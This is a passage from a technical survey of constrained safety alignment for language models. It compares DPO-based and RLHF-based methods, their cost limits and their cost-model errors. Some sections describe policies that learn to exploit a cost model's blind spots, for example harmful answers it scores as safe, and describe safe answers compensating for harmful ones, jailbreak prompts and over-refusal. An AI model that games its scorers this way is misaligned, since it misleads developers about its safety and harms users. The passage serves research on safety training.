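The formula for π_λ is also the basis of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023 that fine-tunes a policy on preference pairs without a reward model or reinforcement learning. With a single reward and no cost, the formula can be rearranged to

R(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

In other words, a policy's probabilities reveal the reward for which it is the best policy, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels Z(x), because both answers in a pair share a prompt. The loss becomes

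L = −E[log σ(β log(π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)))]

where y₁ is the preferred answer. Training raises the probability of y₁ relative to y₂, measured against the reference model. It uses stored answers, so the policy doesn't have to generate text during training, and it needs no critics.

A cost limit creates two difficulties for DPO. The loss needs pairs ranked by R − λC, but raters rank helpfulness and harm separately. The cancellation of Z(x) also removes any fixed zero, so developers can't tell from a model trained this way on harm comparisons whether average cost is below τ.

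Several methods address these difficulties. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) keeps both scoring models and uses them to relabel the data. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calculates λ before training, either with scoring models (MoCAN) or without them (PeCAN). SACPO, by Wachi and colleagues, tunes for one quality and then the other, and has a variant called P-SACPO. Primal-dual DPO (2025) also works in two stages. SafeDPO (Kim and colleagues, 2025) reorders the preference pairs.

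| Method | Separate cost model | How developers find λ |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained DPO | Yes | Adjust it between training runs |
| MoCAN | Yes | Calculate it before training |
| PeCAN | No, a safety-tuned language model replaces it | Calculate it before training |
| SACPO | No | Try several values |
| P-SACPO | No | Blend two trained models in different proportions |
| SafeDPO | No | The reordering uses no λ |
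| Primal-dual DPO, fixed version | No | Try several values |
| Primal-dual DPO, adaptive version | Yes | Adjust it during further training |

### Relabeling the data and calculating the weight

Constrained DPO starts with a trial λ. The reward and cost models score every answer in an existing dataset, and the researchers draw a new label for each pair from a Bradley-Terry model based on R − λC. In the example with three answers, harmful compliance beats safe help 73 percent of the time at λ = 0 but only 25 percent of the time at λ = 0.42. The researchers run DPO on the new labels, estimate the resulting policy's average cost, move λ up or down, then relabel the data and train again. This avoids PPO, but each new λ requires another training run.

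Huang and colleagues remove the repeated runs by working out the right λ from the reference model's answers. In the notation used here, they minimize

D(λ) = β E_x[log E_ref exp((R − λC) / β)] + λτ

where E_x is an average over prompts and E_ref is an average over the reference model's answers. The slope of D at any λ is τ minus the average cost of π_λ, so the curve is flat exactly where the policy would meet the limit. In the three-answer example with τ = 0, the slope is −2.58 at λ = 0, zero at about 0.42 and 1.46 at λ = 1. The curve is convex, so a simple search can find its lowest point.

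The developers can evaluate D without training π_λ. They sample answers from the reference model, score them once and reweight them by exp((R − λC) / β) for each λ they want to try, as in the table for the three answers. Huang and colleagues did this with 1,000 prompts and 128 answers per prompt, then ran DPO once on labels drawn according to R − λC at the chosen weight. The calculation predicted the measured safety improvement of the trained models fairly well.

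The estimate of λ depends mainly on the number of answers per prompt. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable estimate, but with fewer than 100 answers per prompt it tended to be too high, especially for strict limits. This is probably because a small sample often contains no very safe answer, so λ has to be higher to bring the average cost down. The resulting policy would be more cautious than the limit requires.

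MoCAN and PeCAN also state the limit differently from Safe RLHF. They require average safety to exceed the reference model's by a set margin. An offset in the cost scores shifts both averages equally, so it doesn't change the difference between them. But meeting a relative limit doesn't establish that a policy is safe, because a policy can be much safer than a very harmful reference model and still produce many harmful answers.

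This relative limit allows PeCAN to drop the reward and cost models. The researchers first use DPO to train one language model on the helpfulness rankings and another on the safety rankings. The change in an answer's log-probability under each model then serves as its helpfulness or safety score. These scores have unknown offsets, which cancel when the researchers compare the policy with the reference model. PeCAN performed slightly worse than MoCAN, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to inaccuracies in the substitute scores. It also requires training three language models, two to supply scores and one as the final policy.

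### Tuning for one quality at a time

SACPO uses the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product. If π_R is the best policy for reward alone, then

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_R(y | x) · exp(−λC(x, y) / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Developers can therefore train for helpfulness first, then use the result as the reference model for safety training with a KL penalty of strength β/λ. In the three-answer example, the helpfulness stage gives shares of 72, 27 and 1 percent. Safety training at λ = 0.42 then changes them to 23, 69 and 8 percent, the same result as training on both scores together.

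The two stages can use different datasets and even different algorithms. Wachi and colleagues tried Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad and so could use safety labels directly. KTO worked well for helpfulness but did much worse than DPO for safety, and the researchers don't know why. The order of the stages doesn't matter in theory, and most results were similar in either order. Some settings gave clearly different models, possibly because of incomplete optimization or the limits of the network.

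SACPO's main weakness is the choice of λ. Wachi and colleagues tried a range of values for β/λ and compared the results. Without a cost model, they couldn't check during training whether the policy met a limit, so the procedure amounts to training with a fixed weight and then evaluating the policy externally.

P-SACPO reduces the computation needed for the search by training one policy with a deliberately large λ and averaging its parameters with those of the helpfulness-only policy. Averaging the two policies' log-probabilities equally and rescaling would correspond exactly to using half the large λ. Averaging parameters only approximates this, but Wachi and colleagues found that it gave a good range of trade-offs without further training.

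Primal-dual DPO arrives at a similar second stage by a different route. It rearranges the formula for π_λ to express cost in terms of reward and probability, then takes the reward from a policy already tuned for helpfulness. For a fixed λ, the loss for a pair in which y₁ is more harmful than y₂ reduces to

−log σ((β/λ)[log(π_R(y₁ | x) / π(y₁ | x)) − log(π_R(y₂ | x) / π(y₂ | x))])

The original reference model cancels out, leaving the same loss as SACPO's safety stage when both SACPO stages use DPO. Primal-dual DPO also restricts which policies the search may consider, but the paper says developers can omit these restrictions in practice. So if the fixed-λ versions of the two methods perform differently, the cause is probably the settings, the data or the starting model.

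The new element in primal-dual DPO is its rule for adjusting λ. In the theoretical version, several raters label each of the policy's answers safe or unsafe, and the algorithm converts the share of "unsafe" labels into a cost by inverting the logistic function. If three of four raters call an answer unsafe, its cost is log 3, or about 1.1. These labels give the cost a zero point, which harm comparisons don't provide. Collecting them throughout training is expensive, so in the experiments λ was either fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4 or adjusted using a published Beaver cost model.

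SafeDPO is the simplest of these methods. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* describes it as starting from helpfulness pairs and swapping the order whenever the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe. It then runs DPO on the resulting pairs, so developers train only one model. A safe answer always ranks above an unsafe one, even if it is much less helpful. Because the method uses the safety label but ignores degrees of harm, it ranks a bare refusal above a slightly harmful answer, just as it ranks one above bomb-making instructions.

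### How these methods compare with Safe RLHF

Liu and colleagues compared constrained DPO with Beaver-v1, the first-round Safe RLHF model, on 2,000 prompts with five answers each. Reward and cost models scored the answers, and the limit on average cost was zero.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
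| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

The researchers prefer λ = 0.4 because it earns the most reward within the limit. However, Beaver-v1 started from a different base model and its average cost is far below zero, so the comparison partly reflects how cautious each model ended up. A limit on the average can also be weak. At λ = 0.4, the paper reports an average cost of −0.58 with a spread of 16.7. If that spread is a standard deviation and the costs roughly follow a bell curve, nearly half the answers score above zero.

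Huang and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because MoCAN started from the same model as Beaver-v1 and used the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF's first round. GPT-4 Turbo judged safety on prompts from the Safe RLHF study and helpfulness on ordinary requests. At any level of helpfulness, MoCAN was the safest of the methods tested. This is good evidence that a fixed weight can perform about as well as a moving one if developers calculate it well, although the change from PPO to DPO could also explain the improvement.

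SACPO also beat Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and safety when GPT-4 was the judge. Wachi and colleagues compared it with all three Beaver models, although SACPO had no better data than Beaver-v1 and less favorable data than the other two. They tested helpfulness with 129 ordinary prompts and safety with 83 red-teaming prompts. With only 83 prompts, sampling error alone can move a win rate by about 10 percentage points in either direction, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

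Later comparisons were more favorable to Safe RLHF. The primal-dual DPO experiments used the Beaver reward and cost models to score answers. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, the versions with λ fixed between 2 and 4 beat SafeDPO, PeCAN and SACPO and roughly matched P-SACPO, but lost to Beaver-v3. Beaver-v3 may have had an advantage on this test because the scoring models came from the same project. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, both the fixed and adaptive versions beat every other model, including Beaver-v3.

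The adaptive version of primal-dual DPO started from the model trained at λ = 2 and improved its scores substantially with less than an hour of further training. The improvement could have come from the moving penalty, the extra training, or the cost model from the Beaver project, which was introduced at this stage. A run with the same cost model and training time but a constant λ would isolate the effect of changing λ.

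In the 2026 experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF gave the best overall trade-off, ahead of SafeDPO and best-of-N sampling. Both the Beaver scoring models and GPT-4o-mini ranked it first, so the result doesn't depend only on scorers from the original project. The Beaver models rated best-of-N sampling as more helpful than SafeDPO and competitive on harmlessness, while GPT-4o-mini rated the two methods as comparable.

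The judges differed more in how well they separated helpfulness from harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver scores. Its ratings also differed little between best-of-N results at different values of λ, while the Beaver scores changed clearly. The researchers recommend the Beaver models for measuring trade-offs because they separate the two qualities. That is reasonable for checking a cost limit, but high scores from these models are weaker evidence that people would prefer the answers, because a policy can learn behaviors that such models score highly and people don't.

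Direct methods are easier to run. Almost all the primal-dual DPO experiments fit on a single GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory, which the researchers say is too little for Safe RLHF. Direct methods are easier partly because they train on stored answers, but the theoretical guarantees for primal-dual DPO weaken when the dataset covers few of the answers the policy might write. PPO scores new answers from the current policy at every step, so it can penalize a harmful answer that isn't in the original data, provided the cost model scores it as harmful.

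## Limits stricter than an average cost

A limit on average cost lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. Suppose 95 percent of a policy's answers have a cost of −5 and 5 percent have a cost of 20. The average is −3.75, so the policy meets a limit of −3 even though one answer in twenty is harmful. A limit of −4 would rule this policy out, but further training could meet that limit by lowering the cost of the safe answers to −6, which brings the average to −4.7 without removing any harmful answers.

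Later methods penalize each harmful answer separately, leave a margin for error in the average, limit the worst part of the cost distribution, or screen answers when the model responds to a user.

### Penalizing each harmful answer

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this offsetting "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. To see whether it happens in practice, they took a model whose average cost was already below zero even though nearly half its answers scored as unsafe. Training it further under an average limit didn't make it safer, because it already met the limit.

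Their method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces the cost C with C⁺, which equals C when C is positive and zero otherwise. The policy then maximizes

E[R(x, y) − λC⁺(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A safe answer adds nothing to the penalty, however low its cost. In the example above, the average of C⁺ is 0.05 × 20 = 1, and making the safe answers safer can't reduce it. RePO also pushes the policy less toward refusing. In the three-answer example from the previous section, the ordinary penalty that cut harmful compliance to 6 percent raised refusals to 16 percent. A rectified penalty with the same rate of harmful compliance would keep refusals at 4 percent.

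In each training step, RePO splits the batch by cost score. Answers that score at or below zero affect the policy only through their reward. For the others, the algorithm uses the reward minus λ times the cost, all divided by 1 + λ, as in Safe RLHF. It then raises λ by an amount proportional to the batch's average rectified cost, C⁺. This average is never negative, so λ never falls, and once λ reaches the cap the researchers set, it acts as a fixed weight on C⁺.

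Peng and colleagues prove that, with no cap on λ, their problem is equivalent to requiring every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues gave up this ideal rule because no language model can strictly meet it. RePO can only achieve a low average of C⁺, but this still limits how many answers can have a high cost. If that average is 0.1, at most 1 percent of answers can have a cost of 10 or more.

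The researchers compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, the method that trains for one quality and then the other. The first three results in the table come from the Beaver reward and cost models, and the last comes from GPT-4.

| Starting model and method | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
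| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF has an average cost almost 7 points below zero, but 23 percent of its answers score above zero, so its low-cost answers are clearly compensating for high-cost ones. RePO reduced that share to 9 percent without lowering average reward. The Llama results are a better comparison than the Alpaca results, because for Alpaca the researchers used published Safe RLHF and SACPO models that other teams had trained with their own settings. The reward figures come from prompts in a safety dataset, so they don't show how RePO affects answers to ordinary requests.

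GPT-4 judged more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe, a much higher share than the cost model did. Part of the gap could come from the prompts, since GPT-4 mostly graded answers to different prompts. But the cost model also guided RePO's training, so its figures probably make RePO look safer than it is.

RePO applies one λ to every prompt. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) instead gives each training example its own penalty weight, which rises while the model violates the limit on that example. The method is a form of supervised fine-tuning and uses no cost model. It sets a minimum probability of refusal for every unsafe training prompt and a maximum for every harmless one, so it also limits over-refusal.

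Some training examples are mislabeled or have limits that are too hard to satisfy, and enforcing those limits strictly could spoil the rest of the training. The method therefore lets the model exceed a limit, with a penalty that grows with the square of the excess, so one excess of 4 is penalized as much as sixteen excesses of 1. In tests on small models, Hounie and colleagues found that this reduced large violations and mostly preserved performance. The limits apply directly only to the training examples, so satisfying them on new prompts depends on how well the model generalizes.

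### A pessimistic bound and a final test

Developers estimate average cost from a sample of answers, so a policy can appear to meet its limit by chance. HC-RLHF, the 2025 method from Chittepu and colleagues, is designed to make this unlikely. Developers choose an acceptable probability of failure, δ, and set some prompts aside. They train the policy on the remaining prompts under the limit

mean cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ, with K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n

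B is the number of answers in a training batch and n is the number of held-out prompts. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.3 when δ is 0.1. Without the factors 4 and 2, each part of K would be the ordinary allowance for sampling error. The researchers added these factors to make the allowance larger because training checks the policy against the same prompts many times, and the policy may come to look safe on them by luck.

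The trained policy then answers the held-out prompts. Developers calculate an upper bound on its average cost (the sample mean plus t/√n standard deviations) and release the policy only if the bound is at most τ. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and developers can keep their earlier model. The published algorithm compares the bound on the raw costs with zero, which is correct only when τ is zero. For any other limit, developers have to subtract τ from the costs first.

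When δ is 0.1, the procedure has at most a 10 percent chance of releasing a policy whose true average cost is over the limit. The proof assumes that sample means are normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of answers. Developers can avoid this assumption by using Hoeffding's inequality, a more conservative bound that only requires costs to stay within a known range.

This guarantee still concerns the average cost. The policy with 5 percent harmful answers has a standard deviation of 5.4, so with 4,000 held-out answers its upper bound would be about −3.64, and it would pass a limit of −3. The limit used in training is stricter. With batches of 64, the same policy would have a pessimistic cost of about zero, and training would keep lowering that cost. Penalizing the standard deviation discourages rare, very harmful answers, but it also penalizes the policy for unusually safe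 ones.

The researchers ran the whole procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 resampled training prompts, a limit of zero and δ at 0.1, and observed no failures. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, 30 independent trials would all succeed only about 4 percent of the time, so the result supports the promised rate. It is weaker evidence that the final test works, because every candidate passed.

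They also trained Llama-3.2-3B once with each method at five limits, using 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 held-out prompts. They checked the average cost on a large separate dataset.

| Limit τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Missed | Missed |
| HC-RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

The researchers acknowledge that one run per limit can't establish a failure rate. The pattern is expected, since HC-RLHF targets an average cost below the stated limit. Developers using Safe RLHF could get a similar margin by setting a stricter threshold, and they could apply the held-out test to any trained policy.

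HC-RLHF did not visibly reduce helpfulness. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 rated its answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated them more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29. A stricter limit can't raise the highest reward a policy could reach, so the gain in helpfulness is probably due to how these particular training runs went.

### Limiting the whole distribution of costs

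*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses quantiles to compare the policy's full distribution of costs with the reference model's, in a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). The cost at quantile 0.9, for example, is the level that 90 percent of answers do not exceed. If one policy's cost is no higher than another's at every quantile, the first has a safer distribution in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance.

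RAD requires

∫₀¹ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

where Q_ref(q) and Q_π(q) are the costs at quantile q for the reference model and the policy, and κ is the improvement that developers demand. The weights w(q) determine which answers matter most. Different weights correspond to different measures of risk, many of them from finance. The table applies some of them to the policy with 95 percent of answers at −5 and 5 percent at 20.

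| Measure of risk | Where the weight goes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | Equally on all answers | −3.75 |
| Linear | Rising steadily towards the worst answers | −2.56 |
| Value at risk, 90 percent | Only on quantile 0.9 | −5 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 10 percent | Equally on the worst tenth | 7.5 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 5 percent | Equally on the worst twentieth | 20 |

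Value at risk does not depend on how high the costs are beyond the chosen quantile, so here it does not reflect the harmful answers. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does, because it averages the costs beyond that quantile.

To apply the limit, the researchers sample and score answers from both models and estimate the quantiles. They compare the two distributions by solving an optimal transport problem, which finds the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another, and smooth it so that small changes in the policy produce small changes in the result. During training, an answer receives a bonus for each quantile whose cost it does not exceed, and an adjustable weight λ sets the size of the bonuses as training proceeds.

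The requirement is weaker than true dominance because it counts the quantiles where the policy improves and ignores those where it gets worse. Suppose half of the reference model's answers have a cost of −5 and half have a cost of 15. With equal weights, the policy in the table improves by 20 points across 45 percent of the distribution, for a total of 9, which meets the requirement when κ is 8. But its worst answers now have a cost of 20, compared with 15 for the reference model. Chittepu and colleagues prove that RAD lowers the chosen risk measure by at least κ when the policy is nowhere worse than the reference model. If it is worse anywhere, the guaranteed reduction is κ minus the weighted amount by which it is worse. They say this amount typically approaches zero near the end of training. Putting all the weight on the worst 5 percent would rule out the policy in this example, because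 it shows no improvement there.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings. They set κ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10. These settings are comparable because the reference model's average cost was about zero. They used the cost model to count safe answers and the reward model to compare helpfulness. GPT-4o-mini then compared answers on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

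| Weighting | Safe answers (Safe RLHF: 93%) | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF | Less harmful / more harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | Similar | 38% / 40% |
| Value at risk | 88% | Lower | 40% / 32% |
| CVaR | 97% | Lower | 29% / 25% |
| Linear | 94% | Lower | 34% / 29% |
| Wang | 96% | Similar | 25% / 26% |
| Power | 96% | Similar | 30% / 21% |
| Exponential | 96% | Similar | 28% / 20% |

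The Wang, power and exponential weightings all rise smoothly towards the worst answers. Power and exponential gave the best overall results, with more safe answers, similar helpfulness and a lead of 8 to 10 points on HarmBench. Results for equal weighting and value at risk varied widely across three runs, and on average both produced fewer safe answers than Safe RLHF, although the paper concludes that RAD models produce more. Equal weighting should perform much like Safe RLHF, because it amounts to a limit on the average cost when the policy is nowhere worse than the reference model.

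CVaR produced the largest share of safe answers, but its answers were somewhat less helpful. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's and its cost in the tail was lower, which is the tradeoff a developer worried about rare disasters would want.

RAD's cost model learned only from harm rankings, so its scores may have a different offset for each prompt. These offsets cancel in a comparison of average costs but not in a comparison of quantiles, because an offset can move all the answers to one prompt into or out of the tail. Developers who set a limit on the tail therefore have another reason to use safety labels.

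### A fixed penalty that starts at the limit

Certifiable Safe RLHF, the method of Pandit and colleagues, also uses a rectified penalty, but applies it to the average. The policy maximizes

J_R(π) − λ · max(J_C(π) − τ, 0)

with a λ that stays fixed throughout training. For the policy with 5 percent harmful answers and a limit of zero, RePO's average C⁺ is 1, while the penalty here is zero because the average is below the limit. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety only on average, and argue that a limit on every answer would make training brittle. Even on their classifier's scale from 0 to 1, an average limit of 0.5 would allow about half the answers to be clearly harmful.

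According to their theorem, if rewards never exceed R_max in size and λ ≥ R_max/ε, the policy with the highest penalized score exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. The proof is by contradiction. A policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε scores less than R_max − λε, which is zero or negative. The best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, and they assume its score is at least zero, so the violating policy can't have the highest score.

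That last step requires the best policy within the limit to have a non-negative average reward, which the theorem does not assume. Suppose R_max is 1 and ε is 0.1, so λ is 10. One answer has a reward of 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.15, and the only alternative has a reward of −1 and is exactly at the limit. Always giving the first answer scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while always giving the second scores −1. The highest-scoring policy therefore exceeds the limit by 0.15, which is more than the theorem allows.

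If rewards can be negative, the same proof works with λ ≥ 2R_max/ε, because the compliant policy might score as low as −R_max. In the example, λ becomes 20, so the first answer scores −2 and the compliant answer scores higher. Adding a constant to make every reward non-negative gives the same bound, because the shift can double the largest reward. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty used in training.

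The corrected bound requires very large weights. If rewards run from −5 to 5 and the tolerance is 0.05 on a cost scale from 0 to 1, λ must be at least 200. The researchers instead chose a moderate λ by experiment. At λ = 30, every answer moved into the safe region, including answers to jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safety training. But many answers also fell into the low-reward region, and the researchers describe a significant drop in helpfulness. With λ between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe.

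In theory, a large rectified weight shouldn't have this effect. The penalty disappears at the limit, so once λ is large enough to keep the policy there, raising it further changes nothing. In the three-answer example with a limit of zero, any weight above 0.42 would lead to the same policy. Actual training departs from this, probably because the penalty switches on abruptly. When a batch's average cost is slightly above the limit, an update with λ = 30 pushes strongly toward lower cost and can take the policy's average cost well below the limit.

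The comparison with Safe RLHF described earlier changed both the cost model and the penalty. In an appendix, Pandit and colleagues separate the effects of the two by training all four combinations. Human evaluators then judged one answer per prompt.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed, rectified | 70.3% | 63.0% |
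| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Moving | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Fixed, rectified | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new penalty alone added 6 points to the share of safe answers, the new cost model alone added 11, and the two together added 30. The combined gain may exceed the sum of the separate gains because a rectified penalty depends on an accurate boundary. If a cost model scores many harmless answers above the limit, the average may never fall below it, and the penalty then acts like a fixed weight. The two cost models also use different scales, so the same λ penalizes much more strongly with one than with the other. The prompts came from the researchers' own dataset, which also supplied the new cost model's training examples and so probably favored that model.

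### Using the cost score when the model answers

Developers can also use the cost score after training, to choose among a model's answers in best-of-N sampling. Pandit and colleagues score each answer by R − λ · max(C − τ, 0), so the limit applies to individual answers. They prove that if at least one candidate is within the limit, the chosen answer exceeds it by at most ε. This proof also assumes non-negative rewards, so in general the guarantee needs the larger bound on λ. A simpler rule, which doesn't use λ, is to discard every candidate over the limit and return the most helpful of the rest.

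Either way, the guarantee depends on having a safe candidate to choose. If each answer has a 5 percent chance of being harmful, ten independent answers will almost certainly include a safe one. If an attack raises that chance to 90 percent, all ten will be harmful 35 percent of the time, and the system will then need a fallback such as a standard refusal.

Pandit and colleagues tested the rule on ten answers to each of 80 prompts, and a human expert reviewed the selected answers. With their own policy, 76 of the 80 selected answers were safe, and 73 were both safe and helpful. With the Safe RLHF policy, 49 were safe and 44 were both. Selection therefore did not make up for a policy that produced too few good candidates, or for errors in the scores used to choose among them.

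LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (July 2026), calculates λ for best-of-N sampling that selects the answer with the highest R − λC. As in MoCAN, developers find λ from scored sample answers, in this case answers to a small set of calibration prompts. If the safety requirement changes, they can recalculate λ without retraining the model.

LARA does not rectify the cost, so an answer can score highest just by being unusually safe. With λ at 0.6, the value the researchers found for Llama-3.2-3B, a useful answer with a reward of 2 and a cost of −1 scores 2.6. A refusal with a reward of −1 and a cost of −8 scores 3.8, which is higher even though the useful answer was already safe. Under the rectified rule, the useful answer would score higher.

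LARA's guarantee concerns average cost and is exact for π_λ, the best policy at a given λ. Best-of-N only approximates π_λ because it always picks the answer with the top score, though the approximation was close enough in the researchers' tests. The researchers also prove that the estimate of λ becomes accurate with enough prompts and answers, but their bound is too loose to help in choosing a sample size. With scores between −5 and 5, weights up to 1 and β at 1, the bound contains a factor above 10¹⁷.

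The researchers also used the combined score to steer the model word by word, which requires scoring unfinished answers. The Beaver models rated all three steering methods as safer but less helpful than the supervised model. The best of the three used a network trained to predict the eventual score from a partial answer, while the others relied on reward models poorly suited to judging fragments. Best-of-N gave a better balance, but the model has to write several complete answers for each one the user sees.

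### The prompts and scores behind each guarantee

Every guarantee above that covers new prompts assumes a particular mix of prompts or, for best-of-N, a safe candidate response to each prompt. Chittepu and colleagues state that HC-RLHF's guarantee holds only if users send the same kinds of prompts as in the training and test data, and note that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. Suppose a policy's average cost is −6 on ordinary prompts and 4 on jailbreak prompts. If 5 percent of prompts are jailbreaks, the average cost is −5.5, which is below a limit of −3. If the share rises to 40 percent, the same policy's average rises to −2, which exceeds the limit.

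LARA has the same weakness when its calibration prompts differ from real use. The LARA paper suggests repeating the calibration on resampled prompts and choosing one of the higher values of λ. This allows for chance variation among the calibration prompts, but not for a kind of attack that none of them contain.

The guarantees that use a cost model also hold only for its scores, which may differ from actual harm. If the cost model gives an answer with bomb-making instructions a safe score of −5, RePO adds no penalty, HC-RLHF's test counts the answer as evidence of safety, RAD places it among the safest answers, and best-of-N may select it.

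## Errors in the cost score and their effect on the trained model

A cost model can give a harmless answer a cost above zero (a false positive) or a harmful answer a cost below zero (a false negative). Dai and colleagues tested how often their cost models gave answers a cost with the correct sign. They also measured ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a model ranked in the same order as the raters did.

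| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost model, answers classified correctly | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |
| Cost model, pairs ranked correctly | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Reward model, pairs ranked correctly | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |

In the Beaver experiment, the unified models are the scorers trained on data from all three rounds and used only to compare finished policies.

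Raters agreed with each other on only 66.53 percent of safety judgements in the first round, so a ranking accuracy of 70 percent is better than it looks. Much of the error probably comes from inconsistent labels. The classification figures combine false alarms with missed harms, so they don't show which was more common.

The cost model's classification accuracy fell by 11 points after the first round, even though the researchers trained a new model each round. The later answers were probably harder to classify. First-round answers came from Alpaca-7B and fell into two fairly distinct groups, harmful and harmless. Later answers came from policies that had learned to avoid high costs, and some were answers to red-teaming prompts.

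### Why test accuracy doesn't carry over to the trained policy

A test set contains answers that an earlier model wrote, but training shifts the policy toward answers with high rewards and low costs. If the cost model mistakenly gives a few harmful answers low scores, training makes those answers more common.

A short calculation shows how far the error can grow. Let ε be the average squared error of the cost score on the reference model's answers to a prompt. For any policy π, the average size of the error on its own answers is at most

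√(C · ε), where C = Σ π(y | x)² / π_ref(y | x)

and the sum runs over all possible answers y. C equals 1 if the policy is the same as the reference model, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely writes. Suppose the cost score is wrong by 5 points on 1 percent of the reference model's answers and exact on the rest. Then ε is 0.25, which looks small. A policy that writes only those answers has C = 100, and its average error is the full 5 points. A test on collected answers can estimate ε but not C, which depends on what the policy learns later.

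The constructed example in the next table shows how this happens during training. The prompt is a dangerous request, β is 1, and the cost model scores one rare kind of harmful answer as safe. The last three columns give the best policy at each penalty weight, calculated with the formula from earlier sections.

| Answer | Reward | Cost score | Reference model | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
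| Harmful, and the cost model detects it | 3 | 4 | 49% | 96% | 2% | 0% |
| Harmful, and the cost model misses it | 3 | −3 | 1% | 2% | 51% | 52% |
| Refusal | −1 | −3 | 50% | 2% | 47% | 48% |

The cost model classifies 99 percent of the reference model's answers correctly. At λ = 1, the policy's average cost is −2.8, which is below a limit of −2, but 53 percent of its answers are harmful. The cost model classifies only 49 percent of the policy's answers correctly, although its parameters haven't changed. Raising λ doesn't help, because the harmful answers that the cost model misses get the same penalty as refusals and earn more reward.

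A stronger KL penalty limits the damage. With β at 2 and λ at 1, harmful answers that the cost model misses make up 11 percent of all answers. But the stronger penalty also moves the policy less far from the harmful answers that the cost model detects, which make up 16 percent.

Another remedy is to collect new labels on the latest policy's answers, as Dai and colleagues did before each round. In the example, half of the new answers would contain the missed harm, instead of one in a hundred, so the next cost model could learn to detect it. This works only if raters recognize the harm, and it doesn't correct the current policy until the next round.

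Choosing among several answers amplifies missed harms in the same way. Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers contain a missed harm and outscore every answer without one. A system that generates one answer per user shows this harm to 1 percent of users. Returning the best of 10 answers raises the figure to about 10 percent, and returning the best of 100 raises it to 63 percent. Pandit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in theory. When the scores contain errors, their bound on the difference between choosing by estimated scores and by true scores grows with the number of candidates. They suggest picking an answer at random, favoring higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. This makes the choice less sensitive to a single wrong score, but it sometimes selects a worse answer when the scores are right.

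### The 1,000-answer test

Pandit and colleagues, who built a rival cost model, ran the most critical test of the Safe RLHF cost model. They generated answers to 1,000 prompts from their own test data, using both a Safe RLHF policy and their own policy, and scored all the answers with both cost models. Human experts then judged whether the answers were safe.

| Policy that wrote the answers | Cost model | Passed as safe | Experts agreed | Precision |
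|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 91.5% |
| Safe RLHF | Rival | 786 | 714 | 90.8% |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 | 94.3% |
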